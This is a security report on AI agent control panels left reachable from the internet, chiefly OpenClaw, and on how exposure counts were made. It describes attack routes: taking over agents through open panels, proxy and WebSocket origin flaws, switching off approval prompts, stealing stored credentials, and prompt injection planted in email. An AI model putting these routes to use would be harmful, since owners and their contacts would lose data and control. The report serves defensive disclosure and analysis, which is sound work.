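# Exposed AI Agent Interfaces: Finding, Reporting and Fixing Them

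## What an exposed agent interface is and who has to act on it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 such products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, act directly on its surroundings and cope with vague instructions. People usually configure and command an agent through a web page or network service, called its control interface. The interface is exposed if anyone on the public internet can reach it. Most of the methods for finding exposed interfaces and getting them closed come from the older practice of reporting software flaws. These methods fit imperfectly, mainly because the person who has to act is often not the person who wrote the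 software.

### A case from January 2026

For example, someone runs a personal agent on a rented server. They have connected the agent to an inbox, a calendar and WhatsApp, and they let it run commands on the server. They manage it from a web page, but a wrong setting lets anyone with the address open that page.

On 25 January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of control interfaces for an agent named OpenClaw on the public internet, according to MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications in the agent's configuration file. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher also gained root access (full administrative control) inside the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran. Two days later, *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu,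 2026) reported that in multiple cases outsiders could also browse full histories of private chats and file exchanges.

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine or server and takes orders through ordinary chat apps. According to the code history extracted by Willison (2026), the project was first named Warelay, a WhatsApp relay tool, on 24 November 2025, although many accounts, including Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, give its launch name as Clawdbot. It became CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and OpenClaw on 30 January. Reports from the last week of January therefore refer to the same software as Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw.

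OpenClaw is the best-documented case of its kind. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories that researchers filed against the framework between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

### The parts of an agent and what a stranger gains at each

Suppose the owner asks the agent, over WhatsApp, to find an invoice in the inbox and forward it to an accountant. The messaging channel checks that the sender is on an allowed list and passes the request to the gateway, the program that connects the agent to its users, tools and accounts. The agent's software adds standing instructions and earlier conversation, then sends all of it to a language model, often hosted by another company. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. The tool logs in with a stored credential and runs the search, and the answer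 goes back the way the request came.

A stranger who opens the control panel can act as the user. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who gets past the gateway's login as a trusted operator, and the project built its permissions on that assumption. According to Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), an intruder can impersonate the owner to the owner's contacts. The intruder can also filter or rewrite what the owner sees, so the owner may notice nothing.

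The messaging channels contain past messages as well as new ones, and O'Reilly described pulling months of private messages and attachments from every connected platform. Anyone allowed to message the agent can also try to manipulate it through a channel, even if they never find the panel. According to *Security*, the overview page of OpenClaw's security documentation, OpenClaw replies to unknown senders on most chat channels with a pairing code and does not process their messages.

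According to *OpenClaw Control UI*, a guide by the hosting company Kilo, the gateway's control panel lets its user schedule tasks, install add-on "skills", edit the configuration and change the list of commands the agent may run. An intruder who reaches the panel can therefore loosen any restriction that stands in the way. Suwansathit and colleagues placed 121 of their 470 advisories at the gateway's network interface, more than at any other part. They attribute this to the system's structure, in which every other component relies on the gateway to decide whom to trust.

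The model makes an intruder's work easier, because they can make requests in plain English without knowing anything about the machine, and the owner pays for the model's time. Prompt injection also targets the model but doesn't require an exposed panel. The attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction.

Tools let an agent turn text into actions. In OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted operator, commands run on the host machine without an approval prompt. Phones and other computers can also be paired with the system, and OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* lists camera, screen recording and location among the functions they offer.

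An intruder can also take stored credentials. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's data folder may contain secrets. The folder can hold gateway tokens, WhatsApp credentials, login profiles for model providers, and transcripts with passwords that people pasted into a chat. A copied key keeps working after the owner closes the panel, until the key expires or somebody revokes it.

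The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, published by Anthropic in 2024, for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a service that offers such tools, for instance a search over a company's files, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. This creates two risks. An agent stores access tokens for the MCP servers it uses, so someone who breaks into the agent may get those tokens. An MCP server can also be exposed to the public internet without a login, which lets strangers call its tools directly.

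### Exposure, misconfiguration and vulnerability

News reports tend to use these words interchangeably. They call for different responses from different people.

An exposure is a service that anyone can reach from the public internet, whether or not they can use it. On 31 January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys could see more than 21,000 OpenClaw panels, most of which required a token to view or use anything. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* attributes part of the confusion to the word "exposed", which can mean that a panel has a public address, that a scanner can recognise the software behind it, or that a visitor can get in without credentials. Only in the last case does the visitor gain control of the agent. A login page on the open internet is still riskier than no page, because attackers can try to guess the password and a single flaw could let them in.

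A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in one deployment. OpenClaw requires a login by default, and on an ordinary computer its gateway accepts connections only from that computer. An operator can turn off the shared password for use on a private network, but the documentation warns against doing this anywhere the public can connect. If the operator does so anyway, or later opens the private network to the outside, the agent is misconfigured even though its software works as designed.

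A vulnerability is a flaw in the product. CVE-2026-25253, which MITRE dates to 1 February 2026, let an attacker take over a machine running OpenClaw if its owner clicked a link to a malicious web page. The page could reach the gateway on the victim's own computer, change the agent's settings and run commands, so an owner who had kept the panel off the internet was still at risk.

The maintainer can fix a flaw like that for everyone by changing the code once, but a misconfiguration has to be fixed by whoever runs each affected copy. If a thousand operators have switched off the password, each of them has to switch it back on, and none of them will learn of the problem from a report sent to the maintainer.

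In practice these responsibilities overlap. A code fix protects only those who install it, which is why CERT/CC, a long-established American coordinator of vulnerability reports, lists deployment as a separate phase from the public announcement. Maintainers can also make unsafe settings harder to choose. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway no longer starts on an address that other machines can reach unless the operator has set up some form of authentication. That helps new users and those who update, but it doesn't protect a copy that was installed in January and never updated.

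People also disagree about whether maintainers or operators should deal with a problem. OpenClaw publishes a list of findings that its maintainers close without action, including prompt injection that bypasses no other control. The project also says that its default of running commands without approval is "not a vulnerability by itself". This position is defensible for a lone owner behind a working login, but it makes security depend almost entirely on that login. Suwansathit and colleagues found a related weakness in OpenClaw's design, which checks trust separately at each layer. They could combine three advisories, each rated moderate or high on its own, into a complete route to running commands on the host without logging in. Under OpenClaw's policy, a finder who reports an unsafe default may get a refusal instead of a patch, which leaves operators to protect people.

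### Who can act

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* names the main roles in handling a flaw. The finder discovers it, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, or maintainer, who makes the product. The deployer has to install the patch or take another remedial step, and a coordinator helps the others work together. For an agent, "operator" is a more natural word than "deployer". The operator of a personal agent is often one person at home, who is also the user and has no security team to ask.

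CERT/CC also charts how information moves between these roles, with a solid line from reporter to vendor and a dotted line from reporter to deployer. This makes sense for a product flaw, because the vendor has the patch. But to get a misconfigured agent fixed, the reporter needs to reach the deployer, which is much harder because the reporter usually has a network address but no name.

That difficulty brings in two more parties. A hosting provider rents out the server and normally knows which customer is using it. It can forward a warning or, as a last resort, disconnect the machine, but it cannot safely reconfigure a customer's agent. A national response team, usually called a CERT or CSIRT, receives reports about systems in its country and passes them to the affected networks. It may get an answer where a stranger's email would not, but it also depends on someone else to make the change.

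Maintainers also have limited capacity. When OpenClaw got its final name at the end of January 2026, Steinberger said the weekend project had outgrown what one person could maintain, and that he was still adding maintainers and working out how to pay them. Researchers were filing dozens of advisories in the same weeks.

The last group is the people whose data the agent holds. A friend who sent the owner a private photograph, or a colleague who pasted a password into a shared channel, never installed anything and may not know the agent exists. They have no setting to change, and usually only the operator knows who they are. If somebody tells them about the exposure, they can change any password they shared and be suspicious of odd messages from the owner.

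### Coordinated disclosure and its rivals

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a vulnerability. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, who confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two agree on a date for making the flaw public, often within 90 days. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* advises publishing the remedy along with the flaw, because disclosing a flaw favours attackers if the people running the software can do nothing about it. Under OpenClaw's policy, which follows this pattern, researchers should email the project and post nothing until there is a fix, and they receive credit if they want it.

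Some researchers prefer to publish a flaw immediately. They argue that attackers may already know about it and that operators who hear right away can at least disconnect the machine. Public embarrassment also pushes vendors to act on reports they would otherwise ignore for a year. But publication also alerts every attacker who did not know about the flaw, usually before a patch is available.

Staying silent about a security problem protects people only while nobody else finds it. Others will probably find exposed panels, since O'Reilly said a cursory search was enough to turn up hundreds. The argument for never publishing is that if most copies stay unpatched because operators do not update, a public description may help intruders more than owners.

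Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between these positions. It depends on an embargo, a period of silence agreed between a finder and a maintainer who can produce a fix. Thousands of operators who have never heard of one another cannot make that agreement, and when the problem is a wrong setting, there is no patch to wait for.

The public record of a vulnerability usually has two parts, an advisory and a CVE identifier. The advisory describes the flaw, the versions affected and the fix. For example, *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), listed by GitLab, describes how OpenClaw's Mac application used to put the gateway's token and password into the web address when it opened the control panel, which left reusable administrator credentials in the browser. A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-25253, gives a flaw a single name in a public catalogue, so that maintainers, operators and scanning tools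 can all refer to it the same way. An advisory can exist without a CVE identifier, so the number of advisories may differ from the number of CVE identifiers.

One operator's unsafe setting normally gets neither, so if a company checks its systems only against the CVE catalogue, it could run a fully updated agent with no password, open to the whole internet, and the check would not flag it.

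## Tracing how an agent's control interface becomes reachable

Developers usually build an agent's control interface for one person using the machine where the agent runs. Strangers can reach it when a setting opens it to other machines, or when another program or the owner's browser passes their connections along. Whoever finds an exposed interface needs to know which of these happened, because closing one route can leave the others open.

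### Which networks the gateway listens to

A computer usually has several network addresses. The loopback address (127.0.0.1) works only from inside the machine, and the others belong to its connections with the outside. When a program such as OpenClaw's gateway starts, it binds to one or all of these addresses, which means it receives the connections that arrive there. Other computers can't reach the gateway if it binds only to loopback, but if it binds to every address, anyone who can reach the computer can reach the gateway.

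Who can reach a gateway bound to every address depends on the machine. A laptop at home usually sits behind a router that blocks unexpected incoming connections, so only devices on the home network can reach the gateway. A rented server normally has a public address, so the same setting exposes the gateway to the whole internet.

Censys describes OpenClaw as listening locally by default. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, reported the opposite on 9 February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), its researchers found that a fresh copy of OpenClaw binds to all network interfaces, and Techzine reports that they think it should listen only on the local machine by default. If Censys is right, operators opened these panels themselves, but if SecurityScorecard is right, the default put many of them online and the maintainer could prevent the same exposure for new users by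 changing it.

The code supports Censys's account for an ordinary installation made directly on a computer. O'Reilly and Steinberger's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (2026), a patch dated 26 January, extended a security check that already defaulted to loopback when the operator had made no choice. The unsigned *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) compared the company's claims with the then-current version, 2026.2.6-3, and found the same default in the command that starts the gateway. The analysis mostly favors OpenClaw, but it cites the line of code for this point. OpenClaw's current documentation also gives loopback as the default.

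Containers are the exception because each has its own loopback address, separate from that of the computer it runs on (the host). If someone installs OpenClaw with Docker, a widely used container program, and leaves the gateway on the container's loopback address, even a browser on the same computer can't open the panel, because its traffic arrives from outside the container. According to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage*, this is why the project's Docker setup script binds the gateway to every address. The February analysis found the same default in the configuration file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from such a file.

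In early March 2026, a gateway started from the Docker image without the setup script still bound to loopback by default, and users complained that they could not reach it. Sharma and Koc, in *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, told them either to share the host's network with the container or to bind to every address and set login credentials. According to the current documentation, a gateway in a detected container binds to every address unless the operator has configured it otherwise.

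SecurityScorecard was therefore right about the Docker setup but wrong to present it as OpenClaw's general default. Even in Docker, the binding exposes a panel to the internet only if the operator also publishes a port, telling Docker to forward connections from the host to the container, and the host is reachable from outside. A firewall that blocks the port for the host may still let these connections reach the container, because Docker forwards them under its own rules.

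A visitor who reaches the gateway may still need to log in, and the default login setting changed in January. Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, reconstructed the changes from the project's code history. Until 26 January, a gateway required no login if its operator had set neither a token nor a password. One change that day made a login the default, and another removed the no-login mode. By March the mode was back, and Sharma and Koc describe it as an explicit choice for trusted setups on a single machine.

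The dates matter because old copies stay online. SecurityScorecard sorted the panels it found by the product name in their titles, and 39.5% still read Clawdbot, 38.5% Moltbot and 22% OpenClaw. The February analysis concludes that 78% of the panels predate the January login changes. That figure is probably too high, because the project took the name Moltbot on 27 January, a day after those changes, so panels with that name may well include them. The Clawdbot panels are the most likely to lack a compulsory login.

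According to the same analysis, older versions of the gateway already refused to start on an address that other machines could reach if the login mode was "none", and the January change made this check stricter. Carelessly binding the gateway to such an address would therefore not have been enough to produce a panel open to anyone, at least in the versions just before the change.

The relay that connects OpenClaw to its Chrome extension also listens for connections. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28395* (2026) describes a flaw in the relay's code, which treated the address that stands for "every network" as if it were loopback. The relay could therefore open to all networks while the gateway stayed closed, and an operator who checked only the gateway's setting would miss this.

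### When a proxy makes strangers look local

Many operators want to use their agent from a phone or from work. They keep the gateway on loopback, as the project advises, and put a reverse proxy in front of it. Web services commonly run behind a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx or Caddy that accepts connections from the internet, usually encrypts them, and passes them to another program, often on the same machine.

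When a stranger opens the proxy's public address, their browser connects to the proxy, which opens a second connection to the gateway. Because the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, this second connection comes from 127.0.0.1. In versions before the fix, the gateway classed every such visitor as a local user. It could then skip the login and approve the visitor's browser as a paired device without asking the owner.

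A proxy normally adds a header, a line of information attached to each request, that records the visitor's real address. Because visitors can forge this header, the gateway used it only if the operator had added the proxy's address to a list of trusted proxies. The list was empty by default, and until the operator filled it in, the gateway ignored the header and used the address of the connection itself, which was the local one.

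In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw panels online. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), a summary of O'Reilly's article of the same name, reports that many of them were misconfigured or left with development settings. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security that the credentials he could read in open panels ranged from keys for paid online services to the signing keys that software uses to prove its identity.

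It is less clear how many panels were fully open. MITRE counts "hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control interfaces" and then describes what the researcher could do inside, and Krebs on Security and AppSec Adventures also give the number alongside a description of the damage. None of the three gives a separate figure for panels that opened without a login, so a reader could easily conclude that O'Reilly could take over hundreds of agents. Six days later, Censys found that most of the panels it could see required a token, so the number of open ones may have been much smaller.

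According to Fogel and Cohen, O'Reilly reported the problem to the developers. He also wrote the fix, and Steinberger added to it. The patch is timestamped 02:08 on 26 January (UTC+11), which was the afternoon of 25 January in Europe. MITRE dates the discovery to 25 January, so the fix followed very quickly.

O'Reilly and Steinberger patched the gateway so that it no longer treats a visitor as local when the request carries a forwarding header and comes from a proxy the operator has not listed. If the operator has switched off the login, the gateway refuses the connection. It also logs a warning that names the missing setting. The project's built-in security check now warns if the panel is switched on and the proxy list is empty. The patch also explains the setting in the security guide and adds a test that the gateway refuses a visitor who arrives through a proxy without credentials.

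O'Reilly's case shows how a misconfiguration and a vulnerability can combine. An operator who had listed the proxy was safe, so the setup was partly at fault. But the product was also flawed, because the gateway admitted strangers when the list was empty and did not warn the operator.

The patch recognised a proxy by its forwarding header, so visitors who came through a proxy that added no header would still have looked local. The compulsory login introduced the same day covered this gap for operators who updated. OpenClaw has since changed the gateway so that, where a login is required, it rejects requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine because it cannot identify the sender.

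GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), first published on 17 February, describes the same mistake in the part of OpenClaw that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. This component treated any request from a loopback address as authenticated, even if the operator had set a password. Anyone who could reach a proxy that connected from such an address could therefore send the agent invented messages. The entry lists nginx and the tunnels Tailscale, Cloudflare Tunnel and ngrok as software that connects this way. Operators often choose such tunnels to avoid opening a port to the internet.

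In March, version 2026.3.22 fixed a related error in how the gateway determined a visitor's address. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30525*, the gateway now ignores loopback addresses in the forwarding header. The limit on repeated login attempts depended on the same calculation. A maintainer who gets a report like O'Reilly's should therefore look for every place where the code accepts a local address as proof of who is connecting, because fixing one does not fix the others.

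### Reaching the gateway through the owner's browser

A gateway on loopback, with no proxy in front of it, can still be attacked through the owner's browser. The browser runs code from web pages on the owner's computer. If that code connects to the loopback address, it reaches whatever is listening there, and the connection is truly local.

Browsers stop a page from reading most of what other sites send back, but they have traditionally not applied this rule to WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that OpenClaw's control panel uses to connect to its gateway. The browser sends the page's origin, meaning the website it came from, but the gateway has to check it. A gateway that skips this check cannot distinguish its own control panel from a malicious page in another tab.

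CVE-2026-25253 combined a local connection of this kind with a stolen login. The February analysis lists it as a one-click attack that stole the gateway's token through the gateway's address setting. A crafted link could make the control panel connect to an address the attacker chose and send the token there. The attacker's page then used the local gateway to change the agent's settings. According to MITRE, the agent no longer asked its owner before acting, and commands ran directly on the computer instead of in an isolated environment. The attack took milliseconds.

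A firewall that blocked incoming connections would not have helped, because the owner's browser made the connections. An internet scan would not have shown that the machine was at risk either, because it had no services reachable from the internet. Counts of exposed panels therefore leave out everyone who was vulnerable only in this way.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. Techzine dates that release to 29 January, three days before the date MITRE gives for the attack. Anyone who installed the update promptly was protected before the method became widely known.

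Origin checks have proved hard to get right in every configuration. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), an advisory of 12 March rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, describes a flaw in gateways that leave login to a trusted proxy. A browser connection could bypass the origin check, and a page on an untrusted site could obtain administrator access. The properly configured proxy and the owner's valid login both helped the attacker.

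OpenClaw's current rules on wrong passwords reflect the same concern. After repeated failures, the gateway makes a local program wait longer between attempts but never locks it out, so that the owner can't lose access to their own machine. The gateway does limit attempts from a web page in a local browser, counting them separately for each website.

### Local tools that people later put online

OpenClaw's security policy describes the web interface as meant for local use only and "not hardened for public exposure". A program for one person at one machine has little need for separate levels of access, so a single login opens everything. According to Fogel and Cohen, the code that returns the configuration had also never hidden the keys stored in it, on the assumption that any logged-in user could be trusted with them. These shortcuts are reasonable on a private laptop but become dangerous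 when the operator moves the program, unchanged, to a public server.

Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have gone through this move. The protocol offers two main ways to connect an agent to a server. In the first, the agent's software starts the server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly. The server doesn't listen on a network port, so outsiders can't connect to it and it doesn't need its own login. In the second, the server accepts web requests over a network and has to check who is sending them.

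The first version of the specification, dated 5 November 2024, included both kinds of connection but no standard login. It left authentication outside the core protocol and let each client and server agree on their own method. A developer could follow the specification fully and still publish a network server that answered requests from anyone.

The revision of 26 March 2025 added a standard authorisation method based on OAuth 2.1, a set of rules for granting limited access. The user logs in with an authorisation server, which gives the agent's software a temporary token. The software then sends this token to the MCP server with every request. The revision made the MCP server responsible for issuing tokens, which was a lot of work for someone who had written a small file-search tool, though the server could hand the login over to another company's service. The revision also advised servers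 running locally to bind only to loopback, and it required servers reached over the web to check the origin of each connection, the defence that OpenClaw's gateway needed against hostile pages.

On 18 June 2025, MCP's maintainers separated the job of issuing tokens from the job of checking them. An MCP server that uses the standard authorisation method now only has to check tokens and publish which authorisation server issues them. The agent's software must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. Otherwise, a malicious server could use a token it received to impersonate the user at another service.

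The revision of 25 November 2025 dealt mainly with how an agent connects to a server whose operator has never heard of the agent's developer, which happens often. Earlier versions relied on the agent's software registering itself with each authorisation server. The revision recommends that the software instead identify itself by a web address where its developer publishes a description of it. It also supports another common way of finding the login service, and it lets a server request further permissions when a task needs them, so that users do not have to grant everything at the start.

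All three later versions leave authorisation optional. The 2025 revisions describe how to build a login if a server's author wants one. A server with no login can therefore comply with the specification, and researchers have found many on the public internet that accept requests from anyone.

Old servers also keep working, because a client and a server agree on a protocol version that both support when they connect, and many clients still accept early versions. The operator of a server from 2024 may therefore never see an error that prompts an update. Developers who did try to keep up had to follow three sets of rules within eight months, and those who built a token-issuing server in the spring had reason to dismantle it by the summer.

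Many servers also reached the internet without their authors' involvement. Suppose a developer writes an MCP server that runs on a colleague's laptop and searches a folder of contracts. To share it with the rest of the team, somebody installs a bridging program that accepts web requests and passes them to the server. The server still has no login, because it didn't need one on the laptop. Unless the bridge or a proxy in front of it requires credentials, anyone who finds the address can search the contracts. Following the newest specification would not have prevented this, because under it local servers should not use OAuth and should take any credentials from the computer's own settings.

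### Details that leak around the panel

An agent can also reveal information without anyone opening its panel. OpenClaw can announce its presence over multicast DNS, which printers and speakers use so that other devices on the same network can find them. The announcement saves the owner from typing an address into a phone, but it also reaches every other device on the network, including strangers' devices in a café or hotel.

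In *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026), the internet-scanning company Modat reported finding 1,487 hosts that made these announcements between 26 and 28 January 2026. The announcements gave the machine's full name, its local addresses, the port of the control interface, the port for remote logins and the locations of program files. A file location often contains the owner's username. Multicast DNS should stay within a local network, so hosts that appeared in an internet-wide scan were probably answering queries from outside as well.

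Modat then tried the ports that the hosts had announced. It could reach a control panel on 88 of the 1,487 hosts (about 6%), and the announcement and the panel were available at the same time on only 66 of these. For most of the hosts, the leak therefore helped an attacker to prepare but did not give control of the agent. A separate search for control panels found 635, most of which cannot have been among the announcing hosts, so the announcements are a poor guide to how many panels are open. Modat does not report how many of the panels it could reach required a login.

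OpenClaw has since reduced this leak. By default, its announcements now leave out the file location and the remote-login port, and it turns the announcements off when it runs in a container.

Modat's more serious finding concerned exposed files rather than panels. Some web servers list the files in a folder when they have no page to show, and let any visitor download them. Modat found files from OpenClaw deployments listed this way on several hosts. They included logs, identity keys and registration secrets for Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp, and the codes that link a new device to an account. A stranger could use these to impersonate the agent on its owner's messaging accounts, even if the gateway was on loopback and had a strong password.

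Modat does not explain how the folders became public. An operator might place the agent's files inside a folder that a web server already publishes, or start a simple file server to move files between machines and forget to stop it. In either case, the gateway's settings would look correct. The exposed contents are also easy to use because OpenClaw now keeps the login tokens for connected accounts as plain text in a database inside its configuration folder. Its separately stored encryption key does not protect those tokens in the database or in backups.

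## Counting exposed agents and reading the counts

Between January and October 2026, published estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw agents ranged from about 1,000 to almost 500,000. The software spread quickly, but much of the range comes from how people counted. Nearly all the totals are only counts of services that replied to a scanner, but writers quote them as numbers of unprotected, vulnerable or hacked agents.

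### How a count is made

A scan starts with a list of addresses, usually all of the roughly four billion in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system. The scanner tries to connect to each address on one or more ports, the numbered channels on which services listen. Checking more ports finds more services but takes longer. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes two scanners used at Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. The general scanner checks hundreds of ports and services on each machine. On 27 January 2026 it recorded about 350 OpenClaw panels, which were only the ones it reached that day. Cruz's team then built a probe that looked only for OpenClaw, on its default port. It could cover the whole internet in a few hours, and the team ran it daily until 8 February.

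The scanner then identifies the software by a fingerprint, a feature of the reply that shows which program is running. The simplest fingerprint is the web page's title. Others are the site's icon, the HTTP headers sent with the page, the page's text and the names of the files it loads. OpenClaw's file names change with each build, so they can also reveal the version.

Fingerprints can miss real panels and match false ones. For example, a count based on page titles misses panels whose operators have changed the title and includes decoys that imitate OpenClaw. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* says the panels the company found were real deployments, not decoys, but describes no check for telling them apart.

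Whoever makes the count then has to remove duplicates. Suppose an operator opens the gateway's own port and also runs a reverse proxy on the two standard web ports. The scanner gets three matching replies from one agent. Counting addresses instead of replies gives the correct total of one, but it misses an agent if two people run separate agents on the same server.

The last step is to confirm that the service is still online. Scan databases keep old results, and people often rent a server for a few days and then delete it. A count of agents online today should therefore include only those that replied recently.

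### Why the totals differ

Hunt.io, which sells access to a database of internet scans, tried several fingerprints on the same data for *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). Page titles gave 17,590 matches, headers 8,260, and page text about 6,800. These counts aren't directly comparable, because Hunt.io searched for titles on every port but for headers and page text only on two ports that OpenClaw uses. On the default port alone, titles found 8,258 panels, almost as many as headers did.

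The choice of ports therefore mattered more than the choice between titles and headers. Only 47% of the panels Hunt.io found were on the default port. Most of the rest were on the standard web ports, probably behind reverse proxies, where Bitsight's daily probe would have missed them.

Fingerprints also go out of date. Censys counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January by searching for the titles of Clawdbot and Moltbot panels. Its search left out the OpenClaw title, which Bitsight had first seen online the day before, so the count missed the newest copies.

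Most of the apparent growth in SecurityScorecard's count of exposed instances may have come from its switch from title to icon fingerprints during the research. It first found 24,034 instances by title and, within a day, 40,214 by icon, which it presents as the exposure growing in real time. It also reports that 23,505 of the instances showed an active control panel, which is close to the original count by title.

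The count also depends on whether it measures instances or addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's first published figures as 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 instances per address. SecurityScorecard doesn't explain how many of the extra instances were separate agents rather than the same agent answering on another port. Its duplicate removal also looks unreliable. One breakdown lists 4,574 unique addresses by hosting network, but the ten largest entries add up to 7,122. An address normally belongs to one network, so the company probably counted some addresses more than once.

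Bitsight counted more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February. A server that ran for one afternoon counts as much as one that stayed up for all 13 days, so fewer than 30,000 may have been online on any single day. Comparing this total with Censys's one-day figure of 21,639 is therefore a poor way to measure growth.

SecurityScorecard also published a dashboard that it updated every 15 minutes. In February, The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reported a much higher total than the company's announcement had. According to the security vendor Penligent, the website HackMag later put the dashboard's count above 220,000. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, attributed the rise to new users.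 They account for part of it, since OpenClaw was spreading fast, but neither of the company's articles explains whether the dashboard dropped agents that had gone offline. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a separate public list with 250,586 entries. The list records whether each agent is active, so its total may include many that no longer exist.

The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) searched Censys for OpenClaw on 31 March and got 63,070 results with up-to-date scan times. In *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, it compares this with the 135,000 from February and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. But the search covered only four ports, and nearly all the results came from the default one. If 47% of panels were still on the default port, as in Hunt.io's data, the total across all ports would have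 been about 133,000, almost the same as in February. This estimate is rough, because the share may have changed by March, but the drop could come from the search method, so it is weak evidence that operators fixed anything.

In the most recent count, from its annual report, Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*).

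| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 January | Censys | About 1,000 instances | Internet-wide scan data |
| 1–27 January | Cruz | Almost 1,000 instances | Running total from Bitsight's general scanner |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 instances | Page titles, older product names only |
| 3 February (published) | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,590 instances | Page titles, all ports in Hunt.io's database |
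| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 instances | Running total from daily scans of the default port |
| 9 February (published) | Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard's match on site icons |
| February | The Register | Over 135,000 instances | SecurityScorecard's live figures, rules for removing old entries unknown |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 instances | Censys product fingerprint, four ports, recent replies only |
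| October (published) | Sabin | Over 54,000 panels | Censys's annual report |

Claims about the agents' locations have similar problems. Censys placed the largest share in the United States, followed by China, while SecurityScorecard's first figures put China ahead. At least 30% of the instances Censys identified were on Alibaba Cloud, but Censys warned that this partly reflected what it could see. Many operators reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnels, which hide the server's address from a scan. Cruz found that a supposed map of OpenClaw deployments, which spread online in the first days, actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

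### Where the figure of 500,000 came from

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agent software, put the number of internet-facing OpenClaw instances at roughly 500,000 or more in late March. That is about eight times what CyberDesserts found at the end of that month.

The number comes from an interview at RSAC, a large security conference. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told VentureBeat that he had seen 230,000 instances a week earlier. He ran a new Censys search during the interview on 24 March and read out a total of almost half a million. VentureBeat did not publish the search, so nobody can repeat it. CyberDesserts used the same database a week later, so its lower count is more likely due to a different search than to a sudden drop in the number of agents. Maor's search may have matched pages that only mentioned OpenClaw, counted several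 services on one machine, or included old records.

Cato's own earlier figure was much lower. On 25 February, Simonovich (2026), a researcher at the company, reported more than 45,000 from Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected devices.

Li and colleagues also combined the 500,000 with numbers from other counts. They said more than 15,000 instances were directly exploitable, which matches SecurityScorecard's February figure of 15,200. That figure was 35% of SecurityScorecard's 42,900 addresses, but it is only about 3% of 500,000. Li and colleagues also described more than 30,000 instances as having "material security risks". This was Bitsight's count of every panel it could see, which a table in VentureBeat had already relabelled as a count of instances with security risks.

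### AI systems beyond OpenClaw

OpenClaw is one of many AI products that people leave reachable from the internet. According to Sabin, Censys found nearly 268,000 systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 in October 2025. The most common was n8n, a tool for automating work across applications, with nearly 114,000 deployments.

OpenClaw did not exist in October 2025. If each of its 54,000 panels counts as one system in the July total, OpenClaw accounts for about half of the increase.

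Censys (2026) had published higher figures in a preview of the same report, which counted about 183,000 addresses for 43 products in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later. Censys has not explained the difference. Adding a product should have raised the total, so the company probably changed what it counted or how it recognised the software. The preview counts distinct addresses, while Sabin describes systems, and one system can have several addresses. Censys may also have removed false matches. In August it removed them from the preview's figures for industrial equipment, but the correction doesn't mention AI products.

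The growth rate hardly changed, from about 61% in the preview to about 63% in the final report. It is therefore more reliable than either total, as long as Censys used the same method for both dates in each version.

Some of the products whose exposure grew fastest hold especially useful credentials. The number of exposed copies of LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to many different AI models, almost doubled in the nine months. An intruder who breaks into a copy may get the owner's keys for every model provider it uses. Exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications and agents, increased by 169%.

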